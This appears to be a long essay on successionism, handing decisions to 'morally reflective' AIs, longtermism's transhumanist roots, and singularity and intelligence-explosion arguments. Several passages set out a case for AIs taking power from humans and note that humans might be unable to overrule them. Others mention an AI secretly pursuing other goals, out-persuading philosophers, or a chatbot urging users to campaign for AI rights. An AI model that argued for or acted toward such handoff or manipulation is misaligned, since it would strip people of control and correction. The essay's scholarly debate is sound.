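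Kulveit's remaining argument comes close to transhumanism. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and should do so before considering any handover. If a wise humanity chose to hand over power after long thought, that would be very different from drifting into it through competition. On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly said he would like the successor to be a wiser civilisation that uses AI tools to think more clearly. On this view, enhancing humans is an alternative to replacing them rather than a step towards it.

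Vox's reporter looks for an answer in humanism, the view that people can and should achieve flourishing by their own efforts. The reporter rejects the idea that value exists from a cosmic vantage point, arguing that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good reply to Sutton when he invites us to take the universe's point of view, but it does not show that humans should always come first, because a conscious AI would be valuable to itself too.

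Humanists also disagree about how much people should change. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo wrote of a duty to remain "profoundly human". Vox's reporter takes this to mean using technology to cure disease but not to augment the species, and finds it insufficient because humans have never stopped changing; farming, for example, altered our jaws. Torres opposes letting posthumans replace or marginalise our species within the next few centuries or millennia, and is willing to think about them only on a much longer timescale.

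### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

Handing off to AI would not require humans to disappear. While visiting Forethought, the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) made a detailed case for handoff in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The piece gives three reasons why AI could make better decisions than people. Developers can build AI with moral aims, whereas evolution, which had no moral aims, shaped humans. AI could also become far more intelligent than people, and it could keep up when technology changes too fast for human deliberation.

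The blogger does not want to give power to AIs that preserve today's values. Almost every past society did things that now seem monstrous, and ours is unlikely to be an exception. People hardly consider the suffering of wild animals, for example, and may come to neglect digital minds too. The blogger therefore wants the AIs in charge to examine moral arguments and change their priorities when the arguments are good. They should pursue what is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise find a compromise between the moral views that people would hold after careful thought.

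Humans could instead stay in charge and take the AIs' advice. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would follow it when it mattered, since those who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He compares letting humans overrule a much wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a world following a good compromise between moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world without moral guidance would have less than a tenth of that. If continued human control leads to the unguided world, it achieves less than 1% of the best world's value. A handoff with a 2% chance of the best world and a 98% chance of a worthless one would then have a higher expected value. The blogger does not recommend such a gamble, but the example shows how heavily the case depends on these two guesses.

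The essay's actual conditions for a handoff are much stricter. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs should be excellent at philosophy, vastly more intelligent than people, stable in their preferences and unwilling to fix their values permanently. They should also have proved themselves on less important tasks, such as running a company, and then advised humans on major decisions for a period.

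| | Handoff to reflective AIs | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Do humans survive? | Yes | No |
| What do humans control? | The solar system and a large share of resources | Nothing |
| Can humans reverse it? | Possibly, through a legal process, if it happens early | No |

Bentham's Bulldog prefers Faggella's "worthy successor" to a future in which humans rule forever, and agrees with Sutton that AI will probably make most major decisions in the long run. But unlike Sutton, the blogger concludes that if some kind of handoff is coming, people should work to get a good one and fear one in which AIs that merely maximise profits take control.

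It is hard to tell whether an AI is good at moral philosophy. The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests, and then asking the AI whether there are objective moral truths. Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in philosophy, and notes that some users of GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot, were already campaigning for AI rights at its urging. Philosophers might be harder to fool than those users, but a superintelligence would also be much better at fooling people than GPT-4o.

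Bentham's Bulldog suggests reaching handoff by giving political rights to digital minds, which might become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. But if digital minds deserve rights because they are conscious, foolish and selfish ones deserve them as much as wise ones. Giving rights to all of them could therefore put in charge AIs that don't meet the essay's own conditions.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, objects even to rule by benevolent AI. He follows Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, however kindly that power is used. On this account, humans ruled by a benevolent AI would be unfree, like the pets of a kind owner. Bentham's Bulldog replies to worries of this sort that democracy may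 be valuable mainly for the decisions it produces, and that we already leave most decisions to elected representatives. But voters can remove their representatives. Humans would need a similar power over the AIs, and a legal right to take back control is of little use if the AIs can ignore it. Humans could therefore most credibly take back control early on, before the AIs have the immense superiority that Bentham's Bulldog requires for a full handoff.

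## What mainstream longtermist philosophy kept, reworded and dropped

Supporters of succession say openly that something should come after humanity. Academic longtermists also allow for non-human successors, but usually in a definition or a footnote. Greaves and MacAskill say in a note that by "human" they mean Homo sapiens and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". A reader who misses the note could think their paper is only about Homo sapiens.

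That paper and MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) are the two works that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists as the canonical defences of longtermism. Three more works show how the view developed. Beckstead's Rutgers University dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), made the case before longtermism had a name. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the idea of existential risk to a wide readership, and *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) collects 31 chapters by supporters and critics.

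### How five works describe the future

| Work | Enhancement and longer lives | Digital people | Space settlement | Non-human descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, 2013 | Play no part in the argument | Count if they are "valuable successors" | Provides most of humanity's expected lifespan | Part of what "humanity" means |
| Ord, 2020 | Probably part of fulfilling our potential | Count as humanity if they are moral agents | Prominent from the opening pages | Part of what "humanity" means |
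| Greaves and MacAskill, 2021 | Uploading appears only as a way for a dictator to keep power | A "radical" possibility that raises the numbers | A "radical" possibility that raises the numbers | Mentioned in a footnote |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Not needed for the main argument | Barely discussed | Raises the numbers, with details in the endnotes | An endnote allows for descendants who can live in harsher conditions |
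| *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025 | One chapter on delaying ageing | In no chapter title | In no chapter title | In no chapter title |

Beckstead argues that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions or trillions of years. He uses "people" to mean "sentient beings that matter", a broad definition he needs because most species die out within ten million years. He gives our successors at least a 1% chance of surviving on Earth for a billion years and, if they do, at least a 1% chance of spreading to other stars and lasting 100 trillion. Multiplying 100 trillion years by both chances gives ten billion expected years. He concedes that this may sound more like science fiction than academic philosophy, but thinks it would be overconfident to rule it out.

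Greaves and MacAskill are similarly cautious about space. They ask readers whether they would be more surprised to learn that our civilisation had spread across many solar systems or to win the lottery. Most people would be more surprised to win the lottery, which suggests that they do not really think the probability of spreading through space is negligible.

The critical essay *Philosophy Against the Present* connects the digital minds in Greaves and MacAskill's paper with Bostrom and transhumanism. The paper's citations support about half of this. Greaves and MacAskill cite the academic philosophers David Lewis and David Chalmers for the claim that a machine could be conscious. They cite Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and a work by Sandberg for the claims that digital minds would be suited to space travel and use energy efficiently, so their reasons for expecting enormous populations came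 largely from transhumanists.

Moravec wanted uploading so that people could keep up with the machines, but Greaves and MacAskill worry in their paper that an authoritarian leader might scan his brain and have the copy rule forever.

*The Precipice* is closest in tone to the transhumanist texts. Ord dedicates it partly to "the trillions to come". He hopes that our descendants will explore "possible experiences and modes of thought beyond our present understanding" (quoted in the New York Review of Books), which recalls Bostrom's comparison of humans to chimpanzees. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, Ord describes what humanity could lose in terms of how long we might last, how much of the cosmos we might explore and how good our lives might become. He wants to protect humanity so that it can "grow into something even more amazing".

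But the early transhumanists wanted to begin enhancing people as soon as they could, whereas Ord's *The Precipice* treats enhancement as something humanity may choose once it is safe. The task for people alive now is therefore to make sure that later generations can make that choice.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill makes a simpler argument that future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. He asks readers to imagine living through every human life in turn, most of which may still be to come. That would be the case if roughly today's population lived on Earth for as long as the planet stays habitable. The larger numbers are in the book's *End Notes*, where MacAskill cites estimates of 4.3 billion galaxies, from Sandberg and a co-author, and 20 billion, from Ord, that we could reach or affect. He also cites Sandberg's idea that civilisation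 could outlast the stars by drawing energy from black holes.

Judging by its table of contents, the 2025 collection is the least transhumanist of the five, though the chapter titles don't cover everything the chapters discuss. Greaves and colleagues include chapters on forecasting, depopulation, animals, political institutions and the danger of power-seeking AI. Kevin Kuruc and David Manley write about the ethics, economics and demographics of delaying ageing, and the second chapter is a version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord writes of a flourishing civilisation that might last "for a time that is almost beyond comprehension". According to *Summary thread* (2025), in which contributors describe their chapters, Ord finds that speeding up progress is rarely as valuable as reducing existential risk. Bostrom had reached much the same conclusion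 in 2003.

Longtermists have kept the astronomical estimates of future lives and the priority of safety over speed, but they have mostly dropped the transhumanists' hope of sharing in that future themselves. Moravec and Bostrom wrote for living readers who might see the future they described, while longtermist arguments are nearly always about benefits to people who do not exist yet.

### Why the wording changed

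Longtermists rarely discuss the change of vocabulary directly, but they do explain particular choices. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord says he speaks of "humanity" because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, though he doesn't think that only humans count. If we fail, he argues, nobody may be left to push the world towards what is good or just. For the same reason, he extends the word to any new moral agents we create.

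The paper *‘Humanity’* contrasts this kind of usage with the biological one, on which humanity goes extinct when the last Homo sapiens dies. The biological definition is clear, but it does not seem to be what philosophers mean, and their own definitions differ. Beckstead's requires sentience, Greaves and MacAskill's requires moral status comparable to ours, and Ord's requires moral agency. If our only successors were blissful digital minds that could feel but not reason about right and wrong, Beckstead could say that humanity had survived, while on Ord's definition it would have died out.

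According to the New Statesman (2022), when someone asked MacAskill why *What We Owe the Future* did not say more about digital minds, he said the topic was important but "I ended up just not having space". This is believable for a popular book, but he would probably have found space if his argument had depended on them. Including digital minds would have made his numbers far larger, so leaving them out suggests that he thought the case was already strong enough. It also meant he did not have to convince readers that software can be conscious.

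Greaves and MacAskill have a more philosophical reason for playing down the largest futures, which is their worry about relying on tiny probabilities.

Longtermists acknowledge individual debts. Beckstead thanks Bostrom for extensive comments on early chapters of his dissertation and on the project as a whole, and thanks Parfit, who served on his committee. Greaves and MacAskill name Bostrom's 2003 paper and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents, and add that their conclusion follows from "a much broader set of empirical, moral and decision-theoretic views". On this account, they inherited an argument and removed some of its assumptions. Critics are less charitable, and Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, uses the subtitle "Doing transhumanism better".

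### Ancestors who were not transhumanists

Concern about human extinction is much older than the Extropians' list. Thomas Moynihan, the intellectual historian who wrote *X-Risk* (2020), dates the first serious thinking about it to the eighteenth century. He worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, so his history, like Bostrom's and Sandberg's, is an insider's account. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he argues that most earlier Western thinkers believed value was indestructible. Aristotle thought people had discovered nearly everything many times before and would do so again. Kant would have bet everything he owned that at least one other planet in the solar system was inhabited. On such views, human extinction would be no great loss to the universe, because minds are everywhere or always come back.

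Religious stories about the end of the world also lacked the modern idea of extinction, in which humanity dies out by accident and the universe continues without us. In an apocalypse, God brings history to a meaningful close, and conscious life usually continues elsewhere.

Several discoveries made extinction thinkable. Fossils showed that species could disappear, though the naturalist John Ray found this so hard to accept that he supposed the missing animals were still living in unexplored regions. Probability theory gave people a way to reason about events that had never happened. Later, the theory of evolution suggested to some that another species would take our place, but biologists such as Stephen Jay Gould argued that intelligence like ours might never evolve again. The lack of signals from space made it seem possible that there was no other intelligent life to carry on after us.

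The moral argument also began well before the first transhumanist societies. The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Greaves and MacAskill cite him for their view that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs.

Nuclear weapons made the question of human extinction urgent. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the loss of all the generations who would never be born. He thought the stakes were in effect infinite, so even a small risk of extinction was intolerable. Longtermists now call this kind of reasoning fanatical when it is taken too far. J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, also counted the loss of future generations among the possible harms of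 nuclear war.

The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the loss in a 1983 article for *Foreign Affairs*. If the population stayed about the same and people lived to about 100, he wrote, some 500 trillion people would be born over the ten million years that a successful species might last. He concluded that a war that caused extinction would be about a million times worse than one that killed hundreds of millions. Bostrom made the same kind of calculation twenty years later, but Sagan's did not include posthumans, digital minds or other planets.

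Parfit published the most influential version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two is greater than the difference between the last two. Parfit thought the second difference was far greater, because the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and civilisation had existed for only a few thousand. He wrote that if this whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second.

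Parfit later sounded more like a transhumanist. In passages from *On What Matters* (2011) that Beckstead quotes, Parfit suggested that our descendants could spread through the galaxy, and that they may not be human, just as some of our ancestors were not. In the third volume (2017), he thought that future humans or "supra-humans" might achieve goods we cannot imagine. By then he had spent years at the same university as Bostrom, who may have influenced him, but his 1984 argument did not depend on these ideas about our descendants.

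The older history also contains transhumanist ideas. From the 1890s, thinkers now known as the Russian cosmists hoped to resurrect their ancestors, make people immortal and settle space. In 1895 one of them, the rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, imagined capturing nearly all of a star's light. Longtermists therefore inherited the idea that extinction is morally important from utilitarians and writers on nuclear war, and much of their picture of a cosmic future from people who shared the transhumanists' ambitions, some of whom lived a century before transhumanism became a movement.

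### Removing the transhumanist premises

To find out how much of the argument depends on transhumanism, it helps to set it out as a series of premises:

1. People in the distant future matter as much as people alive now.
2. There may be very many of them.
3. Some things we can do now would predictably affect whether they live, or how well, and the effects would last.
4. The expected benefits to them are much greater than the most good we could do for people alive now.

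The first three support ordinary longtermism. Strong longtermism also needs the fourth.

The argument doesn't depend on the claim that people should enhance themselves or defeat ageing. Digital minds and space settlement support the second premise by increasing the number of future people, and space settlement also supports the third, since a civilisation on many worlds is harder to destroy. Without them, the future is smaller but still very large. On Beckstead's odds, humanity's expected future falls from ten billion years to ten million. An improvement of one part in a million, which Beckstead counts as enough for his argument, is then worth ten years of civilisation instead of 10,000.

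Leaving out non-human descendants has a similar effect. If Homo sapiens lasts only about a million years, as a typical mammal species does, there will be about 10¹⁴ future lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Ordinary longtermism therefore doesn't depend on any distinctively transhumanist idea.

Strong longtermism is harder to judge. On the restricted estimate, only work on the safety of superintelligent AI is clearly a better use of new money than malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill trace concern about superintelligence to the computer pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who wrote about it decades before the Extropians. Transhumanists did not originate the idea, but they did much to develop it, so a strict test should remove it too.

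Without it, the result depends on how many people one expects to live on Earth. The table below shows what $100 spent on preparing for pandemics would achieve under four estimates. The last column uses Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the cost and effect of that spending. The third row combines Beckstead's odds with ten billion lives per century. Spending the same $100 on the nets saves 0.025 lives.

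| Estimate for life on Earth | Future lives | Lives gained per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill: ten billion lives per century for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
| Sagan: a stable population for ten million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Beckstead: a 1% chance of lasting a billion years | 10¹⁵ | 0.2 |
| Greaves and MacAskill: a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years | 10¹⁶ | 2 |

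Pandemic work beats the nets in every row but the first, by a factor of four in the second row, which uses Sagan's estimate, and eighty in the last. But the last row requires some faith in technology. If all the world's land outside Antarctica were as crowded as the Netherlands, it would hold about 70 billion people, and a trillion would require fourteen times that density. The second row may also be too high, because Sagan assumed that humanity would survive for the full ten million years. Thorstad has shown that all four estimates are too high if a substantial extinction risk continues every century or families stay small.

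Greaves and MacAskill estimate that NASA's survey of large asteroids gained 0.05 lives per $100 even on the restricted figure, twice as many as bed nets. But astronomers have already found nearly all the largest asteroids, so most of that opportunity is gone.

So without any of these ideas, strong longtermism might still be true, but only by a margin that reasonable changes to the estimates could erase. The first premise and the moral reasoning would be as good as before, but the claim that the far future matters *much more* than anything we can do for the present would be much less secure.

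### Preventing extinction and choosing a future

Longtermists have two main ways to help people in the distant future. They can make humanity more likely to survive, or improve the future if it does. Forethought's *Better Futures* calls these "Surviving" and "Flourishing". The two projects depend on different moral views and different beliefs about technology.

Of the longtermist goals, preventing extinction needs the least technology. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it today certainly affects the distant future. Someone can dislike enhancement, expect nobody to leave the Earth and doubt that computers can feel, and still want to stop a pandemic from killing everyone. That person can accept nearly all of Parfit's 1984 argument while rejecting Ord's hopes for what comes afterwards.

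The moral premises are more demanding. Beckstead needs Additionality, the claim that a period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens. People who hold a strict person-affecting view reject this. He also assumes that the value of one period does not depend on what happens in others. In his example, world leaders are about to build a system to deflect asteroids when they learn that a great many people once lived wonderful lives in an unreachable part of the universe. He thinks it would be odd for the leaders to decide that protecting the Earth had become less important. The example is persuasive against the idea that humanity's future loses value when enough good has happened elsewhere, but it gives no reason to value creating happy people in the first place.

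The case for improving the future depends less on that dispute, and some person-affecting views can avoid the non-identity problem. Greaves and MacAskill consider a "wide" person-affecting view, which compares two possible populations by matching each person in the smaller one with someone in the larger, regardless of who they are. On this view, if everyone in one future is better off than their counterpart in the other, the first future is better, even though the people are different.

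In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen considers a view that puts even less weight on creating happy people. On this view, adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, but adding someone whose life is not worth living makes it worse. The far future can still matter most if it may contain enormous numbers of miserable people whose existence we could prevent. But this is no reason to prevent extinction, because extinction would also prevent the misery. Longtermists can therefore disagree about whether it would be good for humanity to survive.

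The hard part of improving the future is making the improvement last. Beckstead cites the rise of Christianity and the framing of the American constitution as events that changed the course of history for a long time without futuristic technology. But he admits that nobody could have predicted the effects of Jesus's life, and he doubts that people can usefully plan such changes in detail. He suggests indirect measures, such as better education and political systems, whose effects might spread or fade.

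Greaves and MacAskill's best example of shaping a particular future has more predictable effects because it involves superintelligence. An AI in power could keep the same goals indefinitely, so influencing those goals beforehand could matter for millions of years. Without such an AI, dictators die and their successors change the goals. Removing superintelligence therefore weakens the case for shaping a particular future more than it weakens the case for preventing extinction, even though more moral views support shaping the future.

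## The singularity as a limit on prediction

Trying to influence the goals of a superintelligent AI makes sense only if people can foresee something about what it would then do. But in the 1990s some transhumanists expected a singularity, the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee, and they considered it futile to discuss life afterwards. According to Bostrom, other transhumanists thought that AI would probably never bring very sudden change.

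### Three claims under one word

In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. People have since used "singularity" for at least three claims. Yudkowsky (2007) separates them and complains that others combine them into "Singularity paste".

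Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so technology improves faster and faster. Kurzweil (2001) expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A rate that doubles every decade gives about this figure. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years of progress. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when new inventions will arrive.

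The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. He expected that somebody would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

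Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of the same size, the total comes to ten, including the first, and the process stops. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred, and growth continues until it reaches a physical limit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he calls this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

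A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, uses chess to argue that the returns are low. Chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. But the rating scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, so the trend does not establish whether the returns are low.

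The third claim is that humans cannot predict what will happen after superhuman intelligence arrives. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made this claim famous. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that it could come through AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. Yudkowsky calls this claim the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole. Vinge's paper does not use that term, as readers of *FAI FAQ draft* noticed.

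Any one of the claims could be true without the other two:

| What happens | Accelerating change | Intelligence explosion | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves faster every decade, but nobody ever builds a mind cleverer than a human's | Yes | No | No |
| After centuries of steady progress, an AI redesigns itself within a year and then does what its designers intended | No | Yes | No |
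| After centuries of steady progress, people build an AI that is cleverer than anyone and cannot improve itself, and nobody can foresee what it will do | No | No | Yes |

The claims conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will be predictable and will not speed up chip design.

### The horizon argument

Vinge came to the idea partly as a novelist. Writers who tried to work out carefully what technology might do had once been able to put the unknowable millions of years away. Now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it was close. As an argument, the claim runs as follows:

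1. To predict what an agent will do, you must be at least as intelligent as it is.
2. A superintelligence will be more intelligent than any human.
3. Once it exists, its decisions will shape most of what happens.
4. Humans therefore cannot say anything useful about what will happen after it arrives.

Vinge supports the idea of an unbridgeable gap with the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed. Even after a thousand years of the dog's time, it would probably not arrive at a single human insight. A mind that differed from ours in kind, and not just in speed, might be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that animals fail to understand us because they can hardly think abstractly. People can think abstractly, so they might grasp the general nature of a greater mind even if they could not follow its thoughts.

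Vinge did not fully accept the conclusion. He predicted that superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech. He thought they might wipe us out, and he considered which routes to superintelligence might be safer. He also wrote that people could set the "initial conditions", like someone starting an avalanche. That freedom is useful only if we can predict something about the results.

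### Why the unknown seemed a reason to hurry

Yudkowsky drew a bolder conclusion. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) remembers reading one of Vinge's books and knowing at once "how I will be spending the rest of my life". A few months later, aged 17, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". In the email that announced it, *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) said the essay would make clear how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans are and explain why discussing life after the singularity is futile. It also offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

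Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces the essay's opening, which may have been written after 1996. A commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than a revision from 2000. In the opening, Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. Once AIs as capable as humans do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The infinite series adds up to four years. Yudkowsky estimated that computers would match the brain's processing power in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

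The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that only thinking takes time. The twentieth doubling, including making the new chips, would have to take two minutes.

If nobody can know anything about what comes after the singularity, nobody has a reason to hurry towards it, or to reach it at all. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that such complete scepticism would also leave us no reason to try to make the singularity go well. Yudkowsky's case for hurrying needed a further premise. He said in 1998 that he had been sure superintelligences would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become one of them.

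By then he was no longer sure that an ethical superintelligence would spare humanity, since it might have a better use for our atoms, but he still wanted to go ahead. He reasoned that humanity was certain to die out eventually, and that it would not be so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater". He said his support would hardly change whether the dark possibilities had a probability of 0% or 90%. This was a successionist view, though he now wants governments to ban superintelligence.

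Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, gave a different reason for speed. He aimed to reach the singularity by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before more destructive technologies arrived. This is a better argument because it compares one danger with another. But the comparison required him to predict that superintelligence would be less dangerous than those technologies, and nobody can predict that if the horizon argument is right.

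### What people can say about a cleverer mind

Yudkowsky's 2007 summary illustrates the horizon argument with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, you must play chess as well as it does, but you can predict that it will beat you without knowing its moves. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The same formula gives 91% for a 400-point gap and 99% for an 800-point gap. A larger gap in ability therefore makes the result easier to predict, even though it makes the moves harder to predict.

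The prediction works because everyone knows that Deep Blue is trying to win. If its programmers had told it to lose, a wider gap in skill would make its defeat more certain. So an observer who knows an agent's goal and ability can often predict the outcome without matching the agent's intelligence. But chess is a favourable case because its rules fix what counts as winning. An AI told to make people happy might reach that goal in a way that none of them would recognise as success.

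Physical limits also allow some predictions. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted in 1998 that even a dominant AI could not send signals faster than light. People may discover more such limits without being superintelligent. In 1982, for example, physicists used principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Every estimate of the cosmic endowment relies on limits of this kind, so anyone who fully accepts the horizon argument has to reject those estimates too. We can use these limits to rule out some things a superintelligence might do, but not to predict which of the remaining possibilities it would choose.

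In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) defended the horizon against his critics. One critic, Damien Sullivan, had argued that a person with enough time and paper could work through any computation, so no mind would be beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky answered that a person could work through the steps without understanding them. Some computations, he argued, need a machine with a quintillion internal states, while a brain has only about a ten-thousandth as many synapses, so nobody could picture the whole. He was right about this, but a forecaster may not need to picture how the machine works.

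In the same essay, he then used three questions to forecast what might happen to humanity. Would superintelligences need our atoms? Would they value humans? If so, would they upgrade us whether we liked it or not?

| Do they need our atoms? | Do they value humans? | What happens to us |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | We die |
| Yes | Yes | We become superintelligent or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
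| No | Yes | They upgrade us by force, or let us live on, probably in a simulated world, until we choose to grow |
| No | No | They probably leave us alone, or give us all the computing capacity we want |

He said he hadn't "the vaguest idea" of the answers. But someone who doesn't know which of a few outcomes will happen can still say something about the future, and two of his three questions are about what the superintelligences want.

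### From speed to goals

In 1998 Yudkowsky did not think people could choose those wants. He believed that moral questions have true answers, that a superintelligence would find them, and that it would discard any arbitrary goals its makers had given it. He estimated an 85% chance that such goals are certain to fail beyond some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that humans could design. He also warned that programming goals into an AI was "incredibly dangerous".

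Bostrom disagreed that year. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning all the matter in the universe into park benches, and found this implausible only because nobody would want to build one. On this view, greater intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't change them. The goals the designers chose would therefore largely determine what the world looked like afterwards.

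Yudkowsky came to this view gradually. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and in 2001 he wrote at length about "Friendly AI" (AI with benevolent goals). He realised that year that one of his basic assumptions was wrong, but he later criticised himself for then simply repeating his old arguments against trying to restrain technology. Those arguments went back to his childhood. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls his father saying that today's system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry.

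In 1996 Yudkowsky called it futile to discuss life after the singularity, but he took up the subject in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which sketched an early version of his Fun Theory. By 2004 he was proposing that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on that. The institute also changed its purpose. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. On his website, Yudkowsky told readers to forget the word "singularity", which had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and to think about smarter minds instead.

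Once he stopped believing that intelligence brings good goals with it, he no longer saw speed as good in itself, because if the machine's goals were wrong, arriving early would only bring the disaster forward. He came to treat the unpredictable future after the singularity as a design problem, and the hardest part was meeting Good's condition that the machine be docile.

This answers the horizon argument only if developers can give an AI the goals they intend and check that they have succeeded. If they cannot, they may still expect the AI to achieve its goals, but they will not know what those goals are. The uncertainty that Vinge attributed to superhuman intelligence would then come largely from the developers' methods.

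### The horizon in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now forecast an intelligence explosion by dividing it into parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate the software work first, and that loop also has the shortest delays, since developers only have to train a new model. Chip production will probably come last, because building factories takes much longer. The explosion could run on software alone, on software and chip technology, or on all three. If software improvements alone are too weak to sustain it, adding better chips might be enough.

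Forecasts like this divide into stages the process that "Staring into the Singularity" had compressed into one series of doublings, and they allow for delays it left out. They still leave a practical limit on prediction, even though they do not require an absolute horizon. If AI made ten years' progress in one, people would have a tenth of the usual time to notice that a prediction had failed and change their plans. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues compared predicting the course of superhuman AI to predicting a third world war. They thought it was still worth attempting, just as armies rehearse wars they cannot foresee in detail.

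Bentham's Bulldog's case for handoff also retains part of the young Yudkowsky's position. Both rely on a greater mind to work out what is good, and neither tries to describe the resulting world. But Bentham's Bulldog would check the AIs' goals first, whereas Yudkowsky trusted intelligence to supply them.

People who say today that nobody can plan for the world after AGI are right about detailed blueprints, which depend on inventions and ways of life that we can't foresee. Their claim is weaker if they mean that nothing done beforehand can make a predictable difference. An AI whose goals include human survival is more likely to keep people alive than one whose goals don't, even if we understand little about how either would act.

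## Planning past the arrival of superintelligence: long reflection, viatopia and better futures

If people could choose a superintelligent AI's goals, they would still have to decide what those goals should be. Most people who have worked on this question since 2004 propose ways of finding out later what an ideal society would be, rather than describing one now.

| Answer | Who decides | When | What stays open |
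|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | An AI, by predicting what everyone now alive would want | Soon after its launch | The AI's own rules, which people's predicted wishes could rewrite |
| Long reflection (2020) | Humanity, through debate | Once humanity is safe, and before it does anything irreversible | Almost every future except catastrophe |
| "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) | People today on matters that cannot wait, and later generations with AI advice on the rest | Partly before superintelligence arrives | Whatever can safely wait |
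| "Better Futures" (2025) | Governments, AI developers and voters | As late as possible for choices that are hard to undo | Space settlement, the rights of AI, forms of government |
| Viatopia (2026) | Not settled, but many people should share power | Not settled | As wide a range of futures as possible |

### An AI that predicts our wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would not really help him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

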